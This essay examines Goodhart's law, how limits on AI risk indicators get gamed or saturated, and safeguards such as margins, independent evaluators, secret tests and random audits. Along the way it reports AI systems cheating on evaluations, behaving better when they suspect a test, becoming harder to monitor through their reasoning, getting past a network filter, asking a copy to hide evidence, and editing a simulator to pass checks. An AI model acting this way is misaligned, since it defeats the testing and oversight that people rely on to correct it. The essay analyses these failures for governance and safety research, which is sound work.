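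Now suppose an optimiser searches 1,000 random policies. About 240 of them have an indicator reading of −1 or lower, and about 132 of those, or 55%, breach the true limit. One or two have a true risk above +1, which makes them much more dangerous than the average unscreened policy. If welfare rises with risk, the optimiser will find these policies by picking the compliant policy with the highest welfare, without any information about the errors.

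A larger search makes the problem worse. Among a million policies, about 13 read −1 or lower and have a true risk above +2. Even the strict limit of −4.3 fails, because around 34 of the roughly 1,100 policies that meet it breach the true limit, and an optimiser rewarded for risk will choose one of them. The 5% figure was correct for a policy with that reading, but not for one picked for its welfare from a large set.

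Engineers have the same problem when they use a learned model in place of an unknown constraint. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) notes that an optimiser returns whichever compliant option scores best on its objective, and that option can satisfy the learned model but violate the real constraint. The paper therefore measures the "selected risk", the probability that the chosen option violates the real constraint. In the example with 1,000 policies, the risk for a random compliant policy is 55%, while the selected risk is close to 100%.

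### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed errors do fairly little harm, because very large ones almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on how common large errors are. The paper defines a measure M as the true goal G plus an error, and examines what happens to G among the options with the highest values of M. Most of its results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

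With normal errors, the link between M and G weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. Huge errors are rare under a power law, but far more common than under a normal distribution. If the errors follow a power law and G lies between 0 and 1, stricter selection first raises the average value of G, then lowers it back to what it would be without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal may justify selection no stricter than keeping the top 14% of options. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

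To see why, suppose that one test in 500 in the example above breaks and reads −6 whatever the true risk. Out of 100,000 policies, about 110 get a genuine reading of −4.3 or lower, and 200 get a false one from a broken test. Someone who insists on very low readings will mostly be choosing policies with broken tests. About 55% of the policies that meet the strict limit will breach the true one, compared with about 3% when every test works.

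The errors may also depend on the danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting for the measure makes the outcome infinitely bad, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. In their case, extreme errors are more common when the outcome is worse, so the highest readings increasingly come from the worst options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors more generally. If the goal and the error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among options that pass a very high threshold m is approximately:

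m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They show that if the goal varies more than the error does, the fraction is always positive, so selection still helps. Otherwise, selection can do harm. Suppose the most dangerous AI systems are the best at looking harmless. Give true danger a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4, and the two a covariance of −1.5. The fraction is then −0.5/2 = −0.25, so systems with lower danger readings are more dangerous on average. In another case, with an exponentially distributed goal and power-law errors that depend on it, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that selection drives the goal to its minimum.

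The results of both papers apply to constraints with little change, because the options above a threshold are the ones a limit permits. But these results describe the average permitted option, so they leave out the further damage an optimiser does by choosing among the permitted options. The worst effects also require a very strict limit. A limit of −1 permits about 240 policies in 1,000, and a couple of broken tests barely change that group.

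### What the objective leaves out

Measuring every indicator perfectly would not help with something that no indicator covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means getting less of another.

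They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something its objective counts. That would raise its score, so the robot would not yet have reached its best state.

Low values aren't necessarily a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the person must end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very far. Both conditions are plausible for human control, because humans have a lot of control to lose.

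This result carries over to a governance objective almost unchanged, since the argument works for any attribute that the planner can trade for welfare. Suppose the objective limits AI capability, unreviewed faults, concentration of compute and incidents, but includes no limit on the loss of the skills people need to take work back from AI systems. If keeping those skills means giving up any welfare, an unrestricted optimiser will let them disappear. Even the attributes that are limited are protected only up to their limits.

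Shadow prices are another way to describe the same failure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that at the person's true optimum, an extra unit of resources would do equal good whichever attribute received it. That common value is the shadow price of the resource limit. The robot behaves as if resources spent on an attribute missing from its objective did no good.

They also show that constraints can help. If the robot has to leave every attribute missing from its objective exactly as it found it, any improvement by that objective is a real improvement. The person would have to define that restriction without a complete list of the attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

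### Running into a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why training an AI system to maximise an imperfect stand-in for the true reward can work well for a while and then do harm. Early on, improving the stand-in tends to improve the true reward, as long as the two point in broadly similar directions. Once the system reaches the edge of what is possible, it can improve the stand-in only by moving along that edge, which may take it away from the true goal.

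For example, a government has a budget of 10 units to divide between deploying AI (x) and maintaining human skills (y). Its welfare index is 2x + y, but the true benefit is x + 2y. Starting from nothing, it spends in the direction that raises the index fastest, two units on AI for every unit on skills. When the budget runs out, the index is 16.7 and the true benefit is 13.3. The government can still raise the index by moving money from skills to AI. Moving all of it raises the index to 20 but lowers the true benefit to 10.

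In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The environments were small and artificial, with randomly generated rewards, so this percentage isn't an estimate for real policies. The researchers also give a rule for stopping in time, which needs a known bound on how far the stand-in reward differs from the true one. The rule prevented the fall in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

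The simulations did not include separate safety limits. The geometry suggests that such a limit could have the same effect as the budget, because it gives the optimiser another boundary to move along. The limit might stop the growth of whatever it restricts and redirect the optimiser towards something worse.

### Very capable optimisers

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the broadest claim. They study a highly capable AI system with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold. This threshold lies somewhere between the outcome of an untrained robot, which falls over and does no harm, and that of a superintelligent robot, which rearranges the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal.

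To avoid catastrophe, they prove, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

(1/p) × D(v, u)

Here, v is the safety threshold, and u is roughly the score from pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is the same distance between two probabilities as in the formula for the value of information, but with base-2 logarithms. p is a capable system's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the designer has to identify a great many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

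The proof assumes that the system knows its environment perfectly, that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable, and that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent of each other. The last assumption is very strong, since two futures that differ by one grain of sand are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes that people value equally and get a bound of the same form.

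They suggest that the number of bits is prohibitive, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But the size of the bound depends heavily on values that nobody has measured. If v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. This is only a minimum, so the true requirement could be far higher. The theorem shows how a catastrophe could follow from competence, but it doesn't establish that a safe objective is impossibly long.

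A second result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited capability. However little information the objective can contain, some objective and some level of optimisation pressure let the system do better than an uninformed one, provided that the uninformed policies aren't all equally good. The law proves that a safe and useful level exists, but it gives no way to find that level for a real system.

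The first result also applies to a fixed limit on an indicator, because a designer can write the limit into the objective as a huge penalty on outcomes where the indicator is too high. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent for a power grid, whose reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' thresholds. It then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. The agent meets both requirements but leaves the grid close to a catastrophic blackout. The theorem doesn't cover limits on actions, such as a rule that the agent may never edit the simulator. This is another reason to prefer permissions over indicators that depend on results.

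Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from earlier theorems that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They also claim that severe failure is plausibly the default. The theorems don't establish this, because their results depend on the shape of errors that nobody has measured. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that earlier papers on Goodhart's law, including those by Manheim and Garrabrant, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Karwowski and colleagues, did not address which models would be informative about extinction.

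### Whether the pressure stops at the ceiling

Most of these results concern a measure that somebody pushes as far as possible. A defender of ceilings can reply that a ceiling is different, because pressure on the indicator stops once the policy complies. A company with a ceiling of 100 has no reason to lower the indicator to 40, so it should stay within the range where the indicator is well understood.

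The reply is partly right, and the model with 1,000 policies shows where it is right. The table gives the probability that the chosen policy breaches the true limit of −1. The ceiling requires a reading of −1 or lower. The last column again assumes that one test in 500 breaks and gives a reading of −6.

| Rule | Normal errors only | Some broken tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ordering | 4% | 73% |
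| Ceiling, with welfare unrelated to risk | 55% | 55% |
| Ceiling, with welfare rising with risk | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Strict ordering does very well with normal errors, because the lowest of 1,000 readings is strong evidence of low risk. But it selects for extreme readings, so it will almost always choose a policy with a broken test if there is one. Broken tests barely affect the ceiling, as its defender would expect, but its breach rate is already 55% without them.

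In the last row, the optimiser no longer optimises the indicator directly but still maximises welfare. If the most rewarding policies are also the most dangerous, maximising welfare among the compliant policies favours those whose readings most understate their risk. The defender's reply leaves out this second source of pressure on the indicator.

For advanced AI, the last row seems more realistic than the one above it, because giving AI systems more authority and checking them less would often make them both more profitable and harder to control. A stricter ceiling would help against a small search, but a larger search can defeat it, as the 34 policies in a million show. A regulator who relies on a ceiling therefore needs to know the indicator's reading for the chosen option, how many options the optimiser considered, and what the optimiser was rewarded for.

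## Cases in which indicators were gamed, saturated or moved

Governments have enforced limits on measured quantities for decades, and researchers have sometimes checked the measurements against the true values. These checks are better evidence than a simulation because real organisations had money at stake. A limit can fail because somebody changes the reading, because the instrument stops distinguishing safe options from dangerous ones, or because whoever controls the limit moves it. There is now evidence of all three kinds of failure from AI companies.

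### Cars, air monitors and banks

Carmakers have to certify that their vehicles meet federal emission standards before selling them in the United States, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected an official test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

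The first affected cars were 2009 models, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not accuse Volkswagen until September 2015. The official test could not have exposed the software, because the cars ran clean only during that test. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that regulators uncovered the software after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions about emissions from cars in use. Volkswagen later agreed to $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 per vehicle, on top of other settlements. A penalty that large would presumably have deterred the company if it had expected to be caught.

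Volkswagen is a single scandal, so it provides little evidence of how common gaming is. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) comes closer to measuring how often it happens. US counties have to keep airborne particles below a federal limit. To save money, many monitoring sites measure particles only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the schedule in advance. Zou used satellite data to compare pollution around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013.

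Around sites that measured one day in six, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-in-six-day site shut down. The average is small because most counties had little reason to cheat most of the time. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and was close to zero after a month of clean air. City governments may have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy.

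A 7% gap is enough to change whether a county meets the annual limit, which was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If five days in six are 7% dirtier than the monitored day, the true average is about 5.8% above the reading, so a county that reported 14.5 would really be at 15.3. This assumes that the gap persists and that particles at ground level follow the satellite's pattern, although the satellite takes only one snapshot a day of the whole column of air. Manipulation of the monitors themselves looks less common. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas.

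Banks that estimate their own risk are the closest parallel to AI companies that test their own models. Under rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more of the loan the bank had to fund with its own capital. Banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so two banks could lend to the same firm and estimate the same probability of default when only one bank's estimate determined its capital requirement.

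In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold, which cut the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. Across all loans whose capital requirements depended on these estimates, replacing them with actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. That total is a rough calculation and includes every reason the estimates fell short of actual defaults, so the comparison within firms better isolates the effect of banks' incentive to underestimate risk.

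Banks charged higher interest on loans whose risk their estimates understated, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The errors were also larger at banks that were short of capital. But estimates for existing loans did not fall when those loans moved to the new rules, so a regulator looking for employees who had altered old figures might have found none. The error was larger in loans that banks made afterwards. Behn and colleagues think that the rules changed banks' incentives and that this made the models perform worse.

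The distortions in these three cases range from 1.6% to a factor of 40, partly because some readings are much easier to change than others. A county has to persuade factories and drivers to cut back for a day, whereas a car's software can switch on the pollution controls instantly. AI systems are more like the car, because they can easily behave differently from one prompt to the next.

The cases are strong evidence that binding limits distort readings, and the air and bank studies show more distortion where a lower reading is worth more. The cases don't show how large the distortion would be for an indicator of extinction. Researchers could measure it here only because they could check the readings against exhaust measured on the road, satellite data or loans that went bad, and nobody has an independent check on the probability of extinction.

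### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

AI evaluators have trouble agreeing on a measurement even when no limit depends on it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts.

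| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. If a law prohibited the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's standard method but illegal under both alternatives, so whoever chose the scoring rule would decide whether OpenAI could release it.

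A model that steals the answer could reasonably be scored in more than one way. It has not shown that it can do the work, which is a good reason to count a failure. But someone worried about loss of control might care more about the stealing than about the work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

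This case supports a narrower claim than the regulatory cases do. Nobody had capped the time horizon, and the cheating raised the model's score, whereas a company subject to a cap would want a lower one. The evaluation shows that a capability measurement can become unreliable even when no limit applies, but not whether GPT-5.6 Sol would underperform on purpose.

A model would have to recognise a test before it could lower a danger reading on purpose. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. Evaluation awareness, meaning signs in a model's reasoning that it suspects a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Models in the study also took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

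Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 2% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 9.8% of them. If it suspects 20.6%, they will see it in 7.9%. The measured rate falls by about a fifth, although the model behaves no differently outside tests.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares AI evaluation with the Volkswagen case but notes that Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that cheated, whereas an AI model can adapt to test conditions without anyone telling it to. The comparison is fair, but models also misjudge whether they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's 2026 test runs, Claude mistook a real network for a staged one and attacked it. The 20.6% figure comes from an experimental run and covers only the suspicions that the model wrote down, so it isn't an estimate for released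 models.

### Reasoning that monitors can no longer read

OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), can hide misconduct without ending it. Developers have therefore tried to keep the CoT away from the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour during training.

AI developers have sometimes accidentally exposed models' chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened with about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI disclosed similar accidents and concluded that they were unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges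 that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accidents would otherwise have caused. An accidental exposure therefore doesn't always ruin the indicator, but somebody has to notice the exposure and check its effects.

Visible reasoning can also become less useful without any penalty. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that badly specified rewards can have this effect, and mentions other possible causes, such as models reasoning internally instead of in text. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Press reports attribute this to a design that lets the model reason more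 internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that explanation. Google DeepMind also says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning is still legible.

Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring visible reasoning depends on five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and that reasoning must be readable and reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and catch more of it than it would by watching only the model's actions. Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none reports an indicator for every condition.

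When monitorability is falling, a drop in detected misconduct is hard to interpret. METR took GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to evade the monitors. This concern had some basis, as the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A limit on the number of detected faults would therefore be hard to define, because either a rise or a fall could be a warning sign.

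This evidence is more directly relevant to irrecoverable loss of control than an emissions test is, because people need to see what AI systems are doing in order to correct them. So far it shows that AI systems are becoming harder to observe, but not that any model has taken advantage of this to pursue a plan.

### A test that every model passes

An indicator can stop being useful even when its readings are accurate. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. When models failed these tests, the company could argue that the models posed little risk. It can no longer make that argument, but it says that passing the tests isn't strong evidence of high risk either.

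Suppose 20% of models could seriously help somebody make a biological weapon, and that all of these pass the test. If 10% of the harmless models pass too, a pass raises the probability of danger from 20% to:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

Harmless models then get better at ordinary biology until 95% of them pass. A pass now gives:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

A pass now provides almost no evidence that a model is dangerous, even though the test has not changed. A failure still rules out danger in this example, but only 4% of models fail. A legal limit based on the test would prohibit nearly every new model, though most are harmless. Raising the pass mark above the best score so far would leave the limit prohibiting none of them.

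Harder tests are the obvious answer, but they can take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the tests finish. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly for this reason.

Saturation is more relevant to existential indicators than most of these cases, because it can happen without anyone cheating. A growing ability will eventually reach the ceiling of any fixed test, as happened with METR's tasks at about 16 hours. Anthropic has an interest in calling its thresholds ambiguous, since crossing one is expensive, but it says it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure.

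### Anthropic moves its limit

Anthropic changed its limits in February 2026 partly because indicator readings were ambiguous. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment.

Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains the competitive argument that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and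 its rivals didn't.

They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This effect is expected when a limit has a shadow price, and Anthropic, whose limit it was, acknowledges it.

Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place and changed those that had not yet taken effect. It turned its commitment to protect against theft by state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped the lower of two thresholds, which applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic published three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

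Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, although they think Anthropic has become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They had already doubted that it would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency and later whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep, and they welcome the new risk reports, which also cover some models used only internally. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

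Anthropic's reasons may be good, and its rivals' behaviour does affect the total risk. But if a company relaxes a limit when keeping it would leave the company too far behind its competitors, the limit is a risk penalty, even if the company meant it as a ceiling.

This is direct evidence about limits on catastrophic risk, from a company that had put more effort into them than most. However, it comes from one voluntary policy, and a company can lobby to change a law but can't rewrite it.

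### Indicators that stopped something

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best counterevidence. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, as Axios reported in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In early August, once it could no longer rule out that Astra was at the "Critical" level, OpenAI also paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls.

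In September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer.

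These decisions delayed valuable products and no law required them, so a company's own indicators can restrain it. But most of the pauses followed incidents and appear to have been decided case by case. The August pause in work on Astra is the clearest example of a written threshold having an effect, because OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development at the "Critical" level.

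Astra also allows a rough comparison between an indicator with a threshold and one without. The model reached the threshold for hacking ability, which led to stricter controls and a limited release. OpenAI disclosed the large decrease in monitorability, which had no threshold, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Astra is only one case, however, and because hacking is the more immediate danger, OpenAI might have treated the two indicators differently even if both had had thresholds.

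The pauses that followed incidents offer limited reassurance about existential outcomes, because people noticed those incidents and had time to respond. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what a governance objective needs, since OpenAI reportedly acted on a test result before releasing the model to the public. However, outsiders don't know what result would have been good enough for release, and OpenAI could still reverse its decision.

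## Ways to keep a constrained indicator informative

A carmaker programming its cars to recognise a test is a different problem from a regulator trusting a lucky reading, so the two need different safeguards. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes many of the options. Most of them add expense, delay or complexity, or reduce perceived fairness.

### A margin below the true limit

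A regulator that wants true risk to stay below 100 in a million can permit readings only up to 80. The margin absorbs accidental measurement errors, and noisier readings need a larger one. In the earlier example, where the best available welfare is 15√t, the stricter limit lowers welfare from 150 units to about 134. It also raises the shadow price from 0.75 to 0.84, so an optimiser has slightly more reason to tamper.

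A margin can also give a government time to respond. If time horizons double every four months and a response takes a year, the government has to act when horizons reach one-eighth of the limit it wants to keep them below. For a limit of 40 hours, that means acting at five hours, roughly METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

Margins don't help against a distortion as large as Volkswagen's. Making its emissions limit 20% stricter would hardly have mattered.

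### Independent measurement

German banks produced lower estimates of risk when those estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. An outside evaluator doesn't have that incentive unless the company chooses, pays or restricts the evaluator in a way that recreates it.

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations will see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

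Apollo's part is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for models' attempts to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

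Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

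Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

The right to report refusals is valuable because it lets readers distinguish "we found nothing" from "we couldn't look". But OpenAI's assessors all need the company's approval to run their tests, unlike the researchers who exposed Volkswagen by testing cars on the road.

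Having independent evaluators run a test doesn't make the test better. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the settings of the test. Outside evaluators also have little time. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, and gave much of its analysis to AI agents whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

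### Secret indicators

Keeping the questions in an AI test secret makes it harder to game, just as an exam is hard to pass without learning the subject when students don't know the questions in advance. Secret tests are also less likely to end up in a model's training data by accident, as several public benchmarks did with GPT-4.

A secret measure becomes less secret each time a regulator uses it. Suppose a company knows its models' danger scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but not the regulator's limit. If it can submit versions with any scores it likes, it can locate the limit to within a point from seven pass-or-fail verdicts, because each verdict halves the remaining range. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures are most useful when the regulator uses them once and then changes them. He also warns that the people being measured may persuade officials to cheat.

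Secrecy also harms the public. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game, but argues that outsiders cannot properly understand an AI system if its metrics are hidden. A regulator could compromise by publishing the quantity measured and its limit while keeping the test questions secret. Another option, from Manheim's paper, is to publish a set of measures and let an uninvolved third party decide afterwards which ones count. Companies may consider that unfair, and it gives the third party a lot of discretion.

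An AI planner can't apply a limit it has no access to, so a secret indicator has to stay out of the planner's objective and serve as an outside check on its choices.

### Random audits

US counties had cleaner air on monitored days partly because everyone could look up the schedule. No one can plan around a random schedule. If inspectors visit on a random 5% of days, a company that breaks a rule every day for 60 days has a 95% chance of being inspected on a day it breaks the rule, while a company that breaks it on only one day has a 5% chance.

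Random audits work well for detecting persistent faults, such as a team's poor understanding of its own code, which a comprehension audit could reveal on any day. They are much less effective against a single irreversible act.

Random audits also depend on the subject not recognising them. An AI model that can detect tests will detect them even if they arrive at random. Auditors can avoid this by sampling records of real work, but the damage may already have happened by then. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether random sampling can withstand the rare, enormous errors that cause the worst forms of Goodhart's law.

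### Limits on search

A regulator can also leave the indicator unchanged and restrict the optimiser. *Embedded Agency* describes "quantilising", in which an agent picks at random from the options that are good enough, instead of taking the one that scores best. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely to be fine, but a search for an extreme apple might find the rotten one.

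In the earlier model with a million policies, about 1,100 meet the strict limit on readings, and 34 of those breach the true limit. An optimiser that gains from risk will choose one of the 34. An agent that chooses at random from all 1,100 has only a 3% chance of a breach, but this protection weakens as the agent insists on more welfare. If it chooses at random from the 110 with the highest welfare, and these include all 34 dangerous policies, the chance is 31%.

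Marklund and colleagues use a smoother version. Their agent maximises:

λ × (expected score) − (distance from a harmless starting policy)

A smaller λ keeps the agent closer to where it started. AI developers do something similar when they keep a model close to its original version during later training, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also reduce the value an AI system can produce, and suggest that systems could keep learning people's preferences as they act.

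*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect a general limit on optimisation to be worth its drawbacks, because it would restrict all of a system's planning. Under a lexical constraint, that is a reason to prefer a less restrictive safeguard that protects people equally well, but not a reason to go without one. The paper is more favourable to narrower limits, such as not training an agent to write code and the tests for that code together, so that the agent has less incentive to write easy tests.

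Limits on search can fail when an agent builds a successor, because a quantilising agent has no reason to make its successor quantilise. They can also leave a large combined risk when many companies rely on them. If 50 companies each run an independent 3% risk of a breach, there is a 78% chance of at least one. A company can also hide how hard it searched by training 100 versions of a model and reporting only one. A regulator could require it to register every version before testing.

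### Expiry dates and learning from decay

In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) assume that every measure will lose its value under enough pressure. They want each major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that a benchmark lapses unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should.

If a limit disappears when its benchmark lapses, companies gain by delaying the review. If an expired test counts as a failed one, a slow regulator can halt development by accident. Counting it as failed is safer for an existential constraint, but it requires a regulator with enough staff to finish reviews on time. If time horizons double every four months, even a regulator that conducts yearly reviews would face models with eight times the time horizon of those it last reviewed.

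Expiry dates are part of a broader proposal with three principles. "Reflexive oversight" means that overseers regularly ask whether their own measures still make sense. For example, if a platform's AI has learned to raise user engagement by promoting divisive content, engineers, independent researchers and users would meet to discuss who is being harmed and what would count as failure. The US Food and Drug Administration already has a related rule for medical devices that use AI, which requires developers to state in advance how they will modify a device and validate the changes.

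Learning from decay means treating a broken measure as evidence. When Anthropic's models began to pass most of its quick biology tests, the obvious response was to write harder ones. Gasser and colleagues would also ask what they can learn from the failure about the whole approach, such as whether any quick test can separate harmless models from dangerous ones. They suggest watching for scores that suddenly reach the maximum or bunch together, test material that leaks into training, and benchmark gains that don't match real-world results.

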